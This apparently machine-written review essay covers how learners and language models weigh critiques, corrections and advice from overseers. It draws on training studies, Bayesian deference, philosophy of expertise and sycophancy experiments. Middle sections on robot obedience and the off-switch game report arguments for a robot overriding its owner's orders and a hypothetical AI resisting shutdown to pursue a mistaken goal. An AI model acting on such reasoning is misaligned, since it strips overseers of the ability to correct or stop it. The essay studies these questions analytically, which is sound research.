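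Later work by Zhang and colleagues compared critiques with simply telling a model that its answer was incorrect. After reward-only training, their Qwen2.5-7B model still failed 29 percent of its training questions in all four attempts. When told only that its answer was incorrect, it corrected 7 percent of these failures. Adding the right answer didn't help, but a step-by-step critique raised the figure to 55 percent. The model seems to have needed help finding its reasoning errors more than it needed the final answer. But a detailed critique from a stronger model may also contain parts of the solution, so the improvement may not come only from locating the error.

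Song and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the critique with one sentence on whether the answer was correct. Training on revisions then worked less well for both the logic puzzles and mathematics.

### How many possibilities a critique rules out

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, explain mathematically why a learner can learn more from a critique than from a score. Their learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of the task that determines the reward for every action. After each attempt, the learner receives feedback in words but never sees the reward.

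To use the feedback, the learner needs a hypothesis verifier, a test that gives a hypothesis a penalty of 0 if it is consistent with the feedback and up to 1 if it isn't. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads and hears "match". The verifier rules out 0, because that coin could never land heads, but keeps 0.1 and 0.5. It only checks whether a hypothesis conflicts with the feedback, so it doesn't need the right answer.

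For a larger example, suppose a solution has three steps with ten options each, and only one of the 1,000 combinations is right. The learner tries one that has the right first step and the wrong second step:

| Feedback | Combinations left | How the difficulty grows, for L steps with S options each |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 999 | S^L |
| "The first mistake is in step 2" | 90 | S × L |
| "The first mistake is in step 2, which should be option 7" | 10 | L |
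| The full solution | 1 | Constant |

Suppose a problem has three steps with ten options each, and only one of the 1,000 combinations is correct. "The first mistake is in step 2" leaves 90 combinations, because it confirms the first step and rules out one option for the second. "Wrong" rules out only the combination that the learner just tried. With ten steps, a learner told only "wrong" could need up to ten billion attempts, while one told where the first mistake is would need at most about a hundred. A directional correction can be just as useful if the possibilities have an order, as in binary search.

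The last column shows how quickly the transfer eluder dimension, Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty, grows. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the learner could still learn something from each one. An attempt counts if two hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback disagree about how much reward it would earn. The series is short when feedback rules out many hypotheses at once.

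Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback well enough. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis, which either pays off or helps to rule that hypothesis out. After T attempts, its total regret grows at most in proportion to

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

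where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. At this rate, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many attempts, or 4 times as many if the verifier's penalties have a more convenient form.

The guarantee needs three assumptions. First, the learner's set of hypotheses must include the true one, and the learner must know how much reward each hypothesis implies. Second, the learner must have a verifier that can interpret the feedback. Third, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well on average as any other. This allows random mistakes, but an overseer who consistently blames step 2 for errors in step 1 will lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis. To prove that critiques are never harder to learn from than rewards, Xu and colleagues also assume that the feedback distinguishes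 between hypotheses at least as well as the reward does, which a critique like "This is confusing" might not do.

A large transfer eluder dimension doesn't always mean that a task is hard. If the overseer tells the learner the best action, the learner can take it, even if the rewards of the other actions remain unknown and the dimension is infinite.

The theory covers a learner that tracks hypotheses, not one that changes its weights. Zhang and colleagues use it to argue that critiques make Critique-GRPO's search more efficient, but a language model may not rule out hypotheses as reliably as the verifier does. When Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 run an approximate version of HELiX, it did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than when it only reasoned about its next move.

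### Wrong and vague critiques

Real critiques often break these assumptions. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the stuck questions, only 60 percent of the step-by-step critiques were valid, yet training with such critiques still produced the best results. Scoring the revisions probably helps, since a bad critique usually leads to a bad revision, which training then discourages. This helps less if the critic also sets the scores. In the version with step-by-step critiques, the critic's verdict determined the reward, so a critic that approved a wrong answer would have rewarded it.

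The critic doesn't always have to know more than the learner. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques, its average accuracy was 68.1 percent, almost the same as with critiques from an outside model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters worked slightly better than GPT-4o as the critic. Perhaps finding a mistake in a mathematical solution is easy enough that extra knowledge adds little. The ward manager's extra knowledge would probably add more, since the assistant can't find out about this morning's admissions by rereading its forecast.

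Vague comments also have some value. Luo and colleagues compared training on comments in the style of a professional reviewer with training on comments in the style of an ordinary user, who might be unsure of the reasoning but say the answer was the number they expected. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 27.0 percent before training to 32.8 percent with the user-style comments and 35.3 percent with the reviewer-style ones. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, and real users may be less consistent.

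How much vague critiques harm a model depends on the training method. Luo and colleagues also used the same brief comments for critique fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the critiques. Accuracy fell to 9.1 percent, far below its starting level. Song and colleagues' model benefited from predicting critiques, but those critiques were more detailed, and the model was also rewarded for correct answers. A model trained only to write "correct and clear" may lose the ability to solve the problem.

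### How progress changes the corrections

As a learner improves, its mistakes change, and so do the corrections it gets. At first, many of the manager's critiques might be about flu season, which the assistant could have taken into account. Once it does, a larger share will be about days it could not have predicted, like the one when a coach crashed nearby. If it trains on every critique, it will increasingly train on days it can learn little from.

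*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a small model that advises a larger one whose weights can't be changed. When a task fails, another model proposes corrections to the advice, and the small model learns to match a copy of itself that has read the corrections. Some tasks would have failed whatever the advice, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrections from these failures can limit how good the adviser gets.

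For example, suppose the adviser chooses between advice A and advice B. In half of all situations the advice matters, and the task fails 10 percent of the time after A and 90 percent after B. In the other half, it fails 30 percent of the time after either. Corrections from the first kind of situation would teach the adviser to choose A 80 percent of the time, and those from the second kind would teach it to choose A 50 percent of the time, since neither is better. But the adviser can't tell the situations apart, so it learns one probability of choosing A for both.

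If the model starts by choosing A half the time, 38 percent of its corrections come from situations where the advice makes no difference. As it chooses A more often, it prevents some of the other failures, so this share rises. The share reaches 46 percent when the model chooses A 68 percent of the time. At that point the two kinds of correction balance, and the model stops improving. If it ignored nine in ten of the corrections from situations where the advice makes no difference, it would reach 78 percent. Ignoring half of all corrections at random wouldn't help, because the mix would stay the same.

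In practice, nobody labels the failures that advice could have prevented, so Agrawal and colleagues' method, AdviSD, uses a substitute for those labels. The small model calculates how likely the larger model's response was, with and without the advice in the prompt. The method keeps the correction if the advice changes this likelihood enough. It also keeps corrections for moments when the adviser should have given advice but didn't.

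The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to advise two larger models on tasks that involve using software tools. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| How the adviser learned | Advising Gemini 3.7 Flash | Advising Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Reward only | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Reward and all corrections | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Reward and a random selection of corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
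| Reward and AdviSD's selection | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| Reward and corrections where advice made little difference | 61.1 | 58.3 |

The random selection was designed to keep as many corrections as AdviSD would have, so the gain came from choosing the right ones, not just from using fewer. This is good evidence that some corrections are much more useful than others, but weaker evidence for the feedback loop, because the accuracies don't show whether the share of unhelpful corrections grew during training. The proof assumes that each kind of correction always teaches the same thing, but a real overseer may change her critiques as the learner improves. The ward manager could help by telling the assistant which bad forecasts it couldn't have avoided.

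## How much weight a better-informed overseer deserves

All the training methods above depend on the overseer being right often enough, so the learner has to decide how much to trust her. Suppose the hospital's assistant is 70 percent sure that the medical ward will be the busiest on Tuesday, and gives the surgical ward the other 30 percent. The ward manager says it will be surgical, and she is right about this kind of question 80 percent of the time. The assistant should switch to surgical, but it should be less than 80 percent sure, because its own evidence favors the medical ward.

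### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in log-odds. The odds of an answer are the probability that it's right divided by the probability that it's wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If there are two possible answers and the overseer picks the other one,

log-odds after = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(r / (1 − r))

where p is the learner's confidence in its answer and r is the overseer's reliability. For the assistant, this is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, which means its confidence in medical should fall to about 37 percent. If the manager had agreed with it, it would have added the 1.39 and become 90 percent sure.

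| Learner's confidence before | After a contradiction from an overseer who is right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 27% | 7% |
| 70% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% | 32% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 84% |

The learner should switch answers when the overseer's reliability on similar questions is higher than the learner's confidence in its own answer. This rule assumes that the overseer's mistakes are independent of the learner's.

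### More than two answers

Now suppose the hospital has ten wards, and the assistant spreads its remaining 30 percent evenly over the other nine. If the manager says only "not medical", and is right about that 80 percent of the time, the assistant's confidence in medical again falls to 37 percent. But each of the other wards has only a 7 percent chance, so medical is still the assistant's best guess.

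If she names surgical, her remark is much stronger evidence, because a mistaken manager could have named any of nine wards. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general formula. If the overseer's mistakes are spread evenly over the n − 1 wrong answers, the log-odds of her answer against any other should rise by

log(r / (1 − r)) + log(n − 1)

With ten wards, that multiplies the odds by 36. Surgical goes from 3 percent to 55 percent, and medical falls to 32 percent.

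Mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. If half of the manager's mistakes consist of naming surgical, perhaps because an old spreadsheet lists it as the biggest ward, the manager's answer raises the odds of surgical only by a factor of 8. The assistant should then stay with medical, which has a 57 percent probability. So a learner should be more sceptical of an answer that is a common mistake.

### When overseer and learner make the same mistakes

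The assistant and the manager may also use some of the same records. In the earlier example with two wards, say the assistant is wrong 30 percent of the time and the manager 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 6 percent of the time. If shared records double that to 12 percent, the assistant should be only 84 percent sure when they agree, instead of 90 percent.

When the manager and the assistant disagree, the assistant's confidence should fall to 31 percent instead of 37, because if more of the manager's mistakes coincide with the assistant's, fewer of them can explain a disagreement. A learner that shares its overseer's blind spots should therefore give less weight to her approval and more to her objections.

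### When to adopt an expert's opinion outright

Philosophers have asked when someone should simply believe what an expert believes. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006), an expert is someone whose probabilities you would adopt as your own. If the weather forecaster says there is a 60 percent chance of rain, you think so too. Elga contrasts this with a guru, whose judgment you trust completely but who lacks something you know. His example is a forecaster who gives rain a 5 percent chance, unaware that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew. In symbols, where P′ is the adviser's probabilities, H is a claim and X is your extra information:

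expert: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

guru: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

If the ward manager says 118 beds but hasn't heard that eight of the patients she counted are leaving on Monday night, the assistant should forecast 110. Copying her number or averaging it with the assistant's own would waste what the assistant knows.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she was crazy. You could also be wrong about who is a good adviser. He argues that you should give an adviser's conclusion the same weight as yours when she is about as good a judge as you are. Otherwise you could count most of your disagreements as her mistakes and conclude from this that you are the better judge. An assistant could make the same error by grading the manager against its own forecasts instead of the actual number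 of patients. Elga doesn't say how to rate an adviser, which he calls a huge question that depends on the subject.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) deals with experts who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to follow. Suppose you think A and B equally likely. If A is true, the expert is 90 percent sure of A, and if B is true, she is 80 percent sure of B. If you learn that she is 90 percent sure of A, you can be certain of A, because she has that opinion only when A is true. Copying her 90 percent would be a mistake, although she is clearly worth listening to.

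The usual repair is to adopt the opinion she would have if she learned that hers was the expert opinion. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. It would let you count as deferring to someone who is always 80 percent sure of the wrong answer, since learning which opinion was the expert's would also tell her the truth. They propose instead that you defer to someone if, for any decision, you would rather she made it using her probabilities than make it yourself using yours. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust:

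if the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your estimate, given that fact, is at least t

Total trust suits directional corrections well. When the manager says "too low," the assistant learns that her estimate is above 100. If it totally trusts her, its own estimate must be at least 100, but how far above depends on its prior. Total trust can also apply to some questions and not others, so the assistant might defer to the manager about today's admissions but not about the usual course of a flu season.

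An overseer needs more than higher average accuracy to earn this kind of deference. Suppose a learner is 95 percent sure of its answer to half of all yes-or-no questions and 55 percent sure of the rest, and its confidence is accurate. Alone, it gets 75 percent right, while an overseer gets 80 percent right on both kinds. If the learner always adopts her answer, it gets 80 percent. If it keeps its own answer when it is 95 percent sure and adopts hers otherwise, it gets 87.5 percent. But an overconfident learner would keep its own answer too often, and language models are often overconfident.

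### Obeying an order or inferring what the person wants

The same reasoning can justify disobeying an order. Suppose a robot's owner always wants the same coffee, black or white, but presses the wrong button one time in five. A robot that obeys every order makes the right coffee 80 percent of the time, however long it works for her, but one that remembers her past orders can do better. If she has ordered black five times and then white once, the odds are 256 to 1 that she likes it black, so the robot should make black coffee despite her latest order.

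*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person knows what she wants but the robot doesn't, and she gives it a series of orders, occasionally making mistakes. A robot that infers her preferences with Bayes' rule and acts on them never does worse on average than one that obeys, because it can always choose to obey. It does strictly better if she sometimes makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its eventual advantage over the obedient robot, but the longer that advantage takes to develop, because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants.

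The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. If the owner takes milk only in the afternoon, and the robot has no feature for the time of day, it may overrule her every afternoon. In simulations with ten features, a robot missing some of them disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to give the robot too many features than too few.

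They also suggest a way for the robot to notice that it is missing a relevant feature. Suppose three routes differ, as far as the robot knows, only in length, and its owner orders the middle one. Someone who likes short routes would pick the shortest, and someone who likes long routes the longest, so no preference the robot knows about explains her choice. She may have chosen the middle route because the others pass a sleeping baby. In the simulations, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked how many of them some known preference could explain. If too few could be explained, it went on obeying. This removed much of the harm from missing features and didn't make the robot perform worse in the long run when none were missing. It wouldn't catch the coffee problem, though, because a liking for milk explains an order for white coffee.

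The robot also needs a way to infer from orders what the person wants. Picking the preferences that best explain the orders, without any prior, is in theory worse than using Bayes' rule, but it makes the robot at least as obedient to the first order as any other preference-inferring robot. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes, while a Bayesian robot's may change. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers choose methods that err on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

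### A learner that thinks it has nothing left to learn

The stakes are higher when the order is to switch off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason not to disable its off switch, because a person reaching for the switch probably has information the machine lacks.

For example, suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 points if its owner wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. The owner makes the right choice 80 percent of the time. If the robot is 60 percent sure that she wants the plan, going ahead is worth 2 points on average and letting her decide is worth 4. If it is 95 percent sure, going ahead is worth 9 and letting her decide is worth only 7.5. As in the log-odds rule, the robot stops deferring once its confidence exceeds her reliability of 80 percent. If she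 never made mistakes, it would never gain by bypassing her.

The "fully updated deference" objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that a capable machine won't stay uncertain. Scott Alexander explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and unsure only of the colour. When people try to switch it off, it does better by its own standards if it resists, finds out the colour and carries on. It still wants to learn the colour from people, but it has no doubt about its mistaken belief that they want paperclips.

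Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that this could happen only if the designers had given the AI a prior that ruled out what people really want. With a reasonable prior, the AI would ask permission and act cautiously while it still had something to learn. He added that if the prior ruled out the exact truth but allowed something 0.1 percent different, people would probably still be much better off than unaided.

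Yudkowsky answered that a learner stops investigating when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people can now write down to settle far from what people value. He also argued that even a perfect rule would make correction unnecessary rather than make the AI accept it.

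Alexander thinks the disagreement comes down to whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Milli and colleagues' simulations show that this can happen on a small scale, since no number of orders will teach a robot about a feature it can't represent. Their check for missing features helps only if the person's orders look strange enough to the robot.

The log-odds rule covers what the ward assistant should believe. As a simpler precaution, the assistant's designers can decide separately what it may do. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that the manager is wrong, it can tell her so and still schedule the nurses she asks for. The ward will be staffed less well whenever the assistant is right, but the precaution still works if the assistant's confidence is misplaced.

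### How language models weigh a proposed answer

Kawada and Kellis tested how closely language models follow the log-odds rule, using more than ten million trials on twelve open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They first measured how likely a model was to give each answer unaided. They then showed it a proposed answer, either in a user's message or as the output of a tool such as a calculator, and measured again. They describe the change as

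log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the message

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1, because the learner keeps all of its earlier evidence. In arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for all nine models tested. If the ward assistant had a w of 0.4, the manager's contradiction would lower its confidence from 70 percent to 26 percent, instead of the 37 percent given by Bayes' rule. If it had started at 95 percent, its confidence would fall to 45 percent and it would switch answers, whereas Bayes' rule would lower it only to 83 percent.

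A weight below 1 isn't necessarily harmful, since the models were often confidently wrong. A model's most common wrong answer was more probable than the right one on 77 to 96 percent of the eligible questions, depending on the model. Discounting such a prior could improve the final answer, so it's also useful to check how often the models ended up right.

Showing a model a wrong answer close to the right one raised its accuracy on questions it found hard and lowered it on questions it found easy. Where a model almost never succeeded unaided, its success rate rose from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. Where it usually succeeded, the rate fell from 76 to 22 percent in one case and from 100 to 41 percent in another. Kawada and Kellis say the same evidence helps weaker models and harms stronger ones, although their comparison is between questions that each model found hard or easy.

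No fixed level of trust in a source can therefore be right for every question, but ignoring the source is usually worse than always listening to it. For a source that is right 80 percent of the time, Kawada and Kellis estimate that always consulting it lowers a model's accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points, compared with consulting it only when that helps. Never consulting it lowers accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

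The models were most easily misled when someone proposed their own most common wrong answer. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for similar wrong answers. The other eight models accepted theirs at least 94 percent of the time. An overseer trained on similar data could easily propose these answers. The models handled repetition fairly well, largely discounting a message when it appeared a second time, as the assistant should if the manager reads out the same sheet again.

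Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on logic puzzles in which a solution has to satisfy a list of conditions. When they proposed solutions that broke at least one condition, every model adopted them 93 to 100 percent of the time. In separate trials, when the models were asked to check the same solutions and had room to work through them, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90 percent. Qwen3 32B adopted every bad solution when asked to solve the puzzle, even though it rejected all of them when asked to check.

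Because the trials were separate, no model had just rejected the answer it adopted, and the models may not have checked those answers at all. In a related test on science problems, most models did very little work before answering, even when they were allowed to do more. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which adopted 93 percent of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, 45 percent when it worked briefly, and 21 percent when it worked longest. Asking a model to check a correction before using it therefore seems worth trying, but these results don't establish that it would help most models.

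### Expert, friend, calculator

The assistant usually can't measure an overseer's reliability, so it may have to rely on a description of her. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, all nine models accepted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. They also accepted wrong answers more often when a user introduced the number with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points. A calculator deserves more trust at arithmetic, but a user can claim to have used one without having done so.

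Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, varied only the description. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, along with the unanimous answer of up to nine "friends", "experts" or other language models. The answers were right half the time whatever the label, so they carried no information. With nine respondents, the models followed wrong answers at these rates:

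| Questions | "Experts" | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. In a second test, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81 to 95 percent of the time and towards a friend 28 to 40 percent of the time.

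These results show that the word "expert" has a strong effect, but not that the effect is too strong. Nobody told the models that the experts were guessing. If nine experts were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their unanimous answer would be 262,144 times as likely to be right as wrong, before counting the learner's own evidence. By that standard, a model isn't too trusting if it follows them on about a third of the questions where they contradict the correct answer. The model would also have given some of those wrong answers without the experts.

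The effect also seems to come from a source's expertise rather than from its being human. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) showed GPT-4 how accurate each source had been in the previous round, then had it combine pairs of forecasts. It gave forecasts labelled "human" 1 to 2 points less weight, out of 100, than unlabelled ones. Its stated trust in each source didn't reliably match the weights it had used, so asking a model how much it trusts its overseer is a poor substitute for measuring how much it changes its answers in response.

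### People usually move too little

Psychologists have measured the same thing in people for decades. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises. The weight of advice is

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so 0 means ignoring the adviser and 1 means adopting her number. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 sets of data from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 percent towards neutral ones and 48 percent towards high-quality ones. Information about the adviser's quality was the only factor that independently predicted the overall weight.

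If the adviser is as accurate as you are and makes independent mistakes, the best weight is 50 percent. For a better adviser it is higher. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use the standard formula for bell-curve beliefs:

new estimate = (own estimate + k × advice) / (1 + k)

where k is the square of your own spread divided by the adviser's. If the assistant forecasts 100 beds with a spread of 20, and the manager says 118 with a spread of 10, k is 4. The assistant should move 80 percent of the way, to 114.4. A person who moved the average 48 percent would stop at 108.6. People also seem to hold on to their first estimate when the advice comes from AI. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment with 69 people, participants who saw recommendations from two AI systems still put about a third of the weight on their own first guess.

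The averages don't show how much people differ in their responses to advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 revisions from 49 studies and separated people who ignored the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people ignored the advice than compromised, and few adopted it completely. An average weight of 37 percent could mean that everyone moved 37 percent of the way towards the advice, or that about a quarter of people didn't move and the rest went halfway.

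People and the models in Kawada and Kellis's tests therefore seem to err in opposite directions, with people keeping too much of their first opinion and the models too little. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, since one is of how far an estimate moves and the other is of log-odds. One common explanation for people's caution is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. A model given only "too low" doesn't have the overseer's reasons either, so lacking them can't be enough by itself to make a learner cautious.

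## Language models that yield too little or too much when told they are wrong

A language model told "that's wrong" can err by dropping a right answer or by keeping a wrong one. The ward assistant makes the first mistake if it lowers a good forecast because the manager misread her sheet. It makes the second if it repeats "100 beds" after she has told it about the weekend's flu patients. The models in Kawada and Kellis's tests gave too little weight to their first answers, but other experiments have found models that give theirs too much, and sometimes one model does both.

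### When the model can see its own answer

Kumaran and colleagues got language models to make both errors in a test of whether they change their minds about a city's latitude. After the model chose between two options, a fictional adviser with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the answer would not work with people, who would remember what they had chosen. The researchers measured confidence using the probabilities the model gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

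Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1 percent of the time when it could. When it saw its first answer and got no advice, it always kept that answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. The first figure is an average of ratios, so trials where Bayes' rule prescribes almost no change could inflate it. But the plain difference is also large, since opposing advice left Gemma's confidence in its first answer about 30 points below what Bayes' rule prescribes.

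These two errors can nearly cancel out. Suppose Gemma is 75 percent sure of an answer it can see, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall by 19 points, to 56 percent. Seeing its own answer raises its confidence by about 21 points, but it over-reacts to the disagreement by a factor of about 2, which lowers its confidence by 37 or 38 points. It ends up about 59 percent sure, close to the correct 56 percent. If it can't see its first answer, its confidence gets no boost and the over-reaction is larger, so its confidence falls to about 27 percent and it switches answers when it shouldn't.

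The balance between the two errors varied by model:

| After opposing advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its mind, first answer hidden | 85% | 74% | 88% | 82% |
| Changed its mind, first answer visible | 39% | 39% | 84% | 36% |
| Size of update ÷ benchmark, answer hidden | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 | – |
| Error in final confidence, answer hidden | −30 points | −34 points | −31 points | – |
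| Error in final confidence, answer visible | +9 points | +1 point | −25 points | – |

For Gemma 3 27B, the errors cancelled almost exactly on average. When told it was wrong, GPT-4o changed its answer nearly as often whether or not that answer was shown to it. OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence.

Gemma wasn't just copying its earlier answer. In a test with a trivial question, which of two numbers is even, the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when it was shown the answer it had given. Its behavior also depended on whose answer the prompt said it was. When the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

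Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have two separate tendencies, to stay consistent with their own choices and to overreact to contradiction. They doubt that sycophancy fully explains the results, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement too, and these models barely did.

Training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential, but this suggestion was not tested. The studies reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) disagree about when the problem starts. In one, small models dropped about half of their answers when challenged without being given a reason, even before any training on human ratings. In another, models became more likely to give in mainly during training on people's preferences.

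In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answers. The hidden condition is more like an automated system that passes on a question and a correction but leaves out the model's first answer. A developer who removes earlier answers to save space could therefore make a model much easier to sway.

### How people differ

Gemma 3 12B tended to keep an answer it couldn't see only when its confidence was far above its adviser's accuracy, though Bayes' rule requires it to be only slightly above. When the adviser was right 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more often than not unless it was at least 77 percent sure. When the adviser was right 60 percent of the time, the threshold was 92 percent, so Gemma in effect treated her as if she were right 92 percent of the time. When the adviser was right 70 percent of the time, the threshold was 96 percent.

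Psychologists long thought that people make the opposite mistake. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) reports that people revise their opinions in an orderly way but by too little. It takes two to five observations to move them as far as a single observation should. Edwards thought that people understood each observation well enough by itself, and that they revised too little mainly because they had difficulty combining the evidence.

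Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that people's updates were closer to Bayes' rule when each piece of evidence was weaker. But researchers rarely tested very weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues point to a review of 21 papers in which no experiment of the relevant kind used evidence that was right less than 60 percent of the time. This helps explain why the over-reaction they found in their card experiment had gone unnoticed.

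They fitted this formula to the results:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

People overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, where strength is the log-odds that the evidence justifies, starting from even odds. Evidence that should make someone 51 percent sure makes them about 52 percent sure, while evidence that should make them 90 percent sure makes them only about 83 percent sure. People are about right when the evidence should make them 64 percent sure. Those with more practice in the experiment made smaller errors in both directions.

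Gemma's thresholds don't show this crossover. It over-reacted to an adviser with 70 percent accuracy, whereas people would already under-react slightly to evidence of that strength. The comparison is loose because the people started with no opinion about the cards, while Gemma had already chosen a latitude.

*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers a more general explanation of the human pattern, in which people start with a guess, based on experience, about how much news should change their minds, then adjust that guess too little for the specific case. A language model could do something similar. If most of the objections in its training data came from people who were right, it might treat every objection as fairly strong evidence, even when the prompt gives the adviser's accuracy as 50 percent. No one seems to have tested this directly.

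### When unexplained pushback helps

Users often object without giving a reason or another answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Whether this makes a model more accurate overall depends on how many right answers it abandons and how many wrong ones it fixes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the model's accuracy before the objection, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. The objection helps if a is below c / (c + k).

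Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and is then told that every answer is wrong. If it corrects 40 percent of its wrong answers, it fixes 8 of the 20. Its accuracy improves only if it abandons fewer than 8 of its 80 right answers, or 10 percent. For a model that starts at 95 percent accuracy and corrects the same share of its errors, the limit is about 2 percent, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose.

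Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on trivia questions, using four scripted styles of pushback. The models replaced 41.8 and 43.1 percent of their right answers with wrong ones, respectively, and fixed only about 13 percent of their wrong answers. At those rates, pushback raises accuracy only for a model that initially answers less than about 24 percent of questions correctly.

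Lee found better results when models could write longer replies before giving a final answer. Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a science test. They received the "Are you sure?" objection after every answer, and Lee limited the number of tokens in their replies before asking for a final answer.

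| Model and test | Limit on reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
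| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With longer replies, the models corrected many more wrong answers, while the number of right answers they abandoned stayed about the same or rose slightly. The gains were statistically significant for the Qwen models but not for OLMo. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo's estimated accuracy fell by 1.2 points even with long replies, because its starting accuracy of 76.6 percent was above its break-even point of 74.2 percent. This drop could be due to chance.

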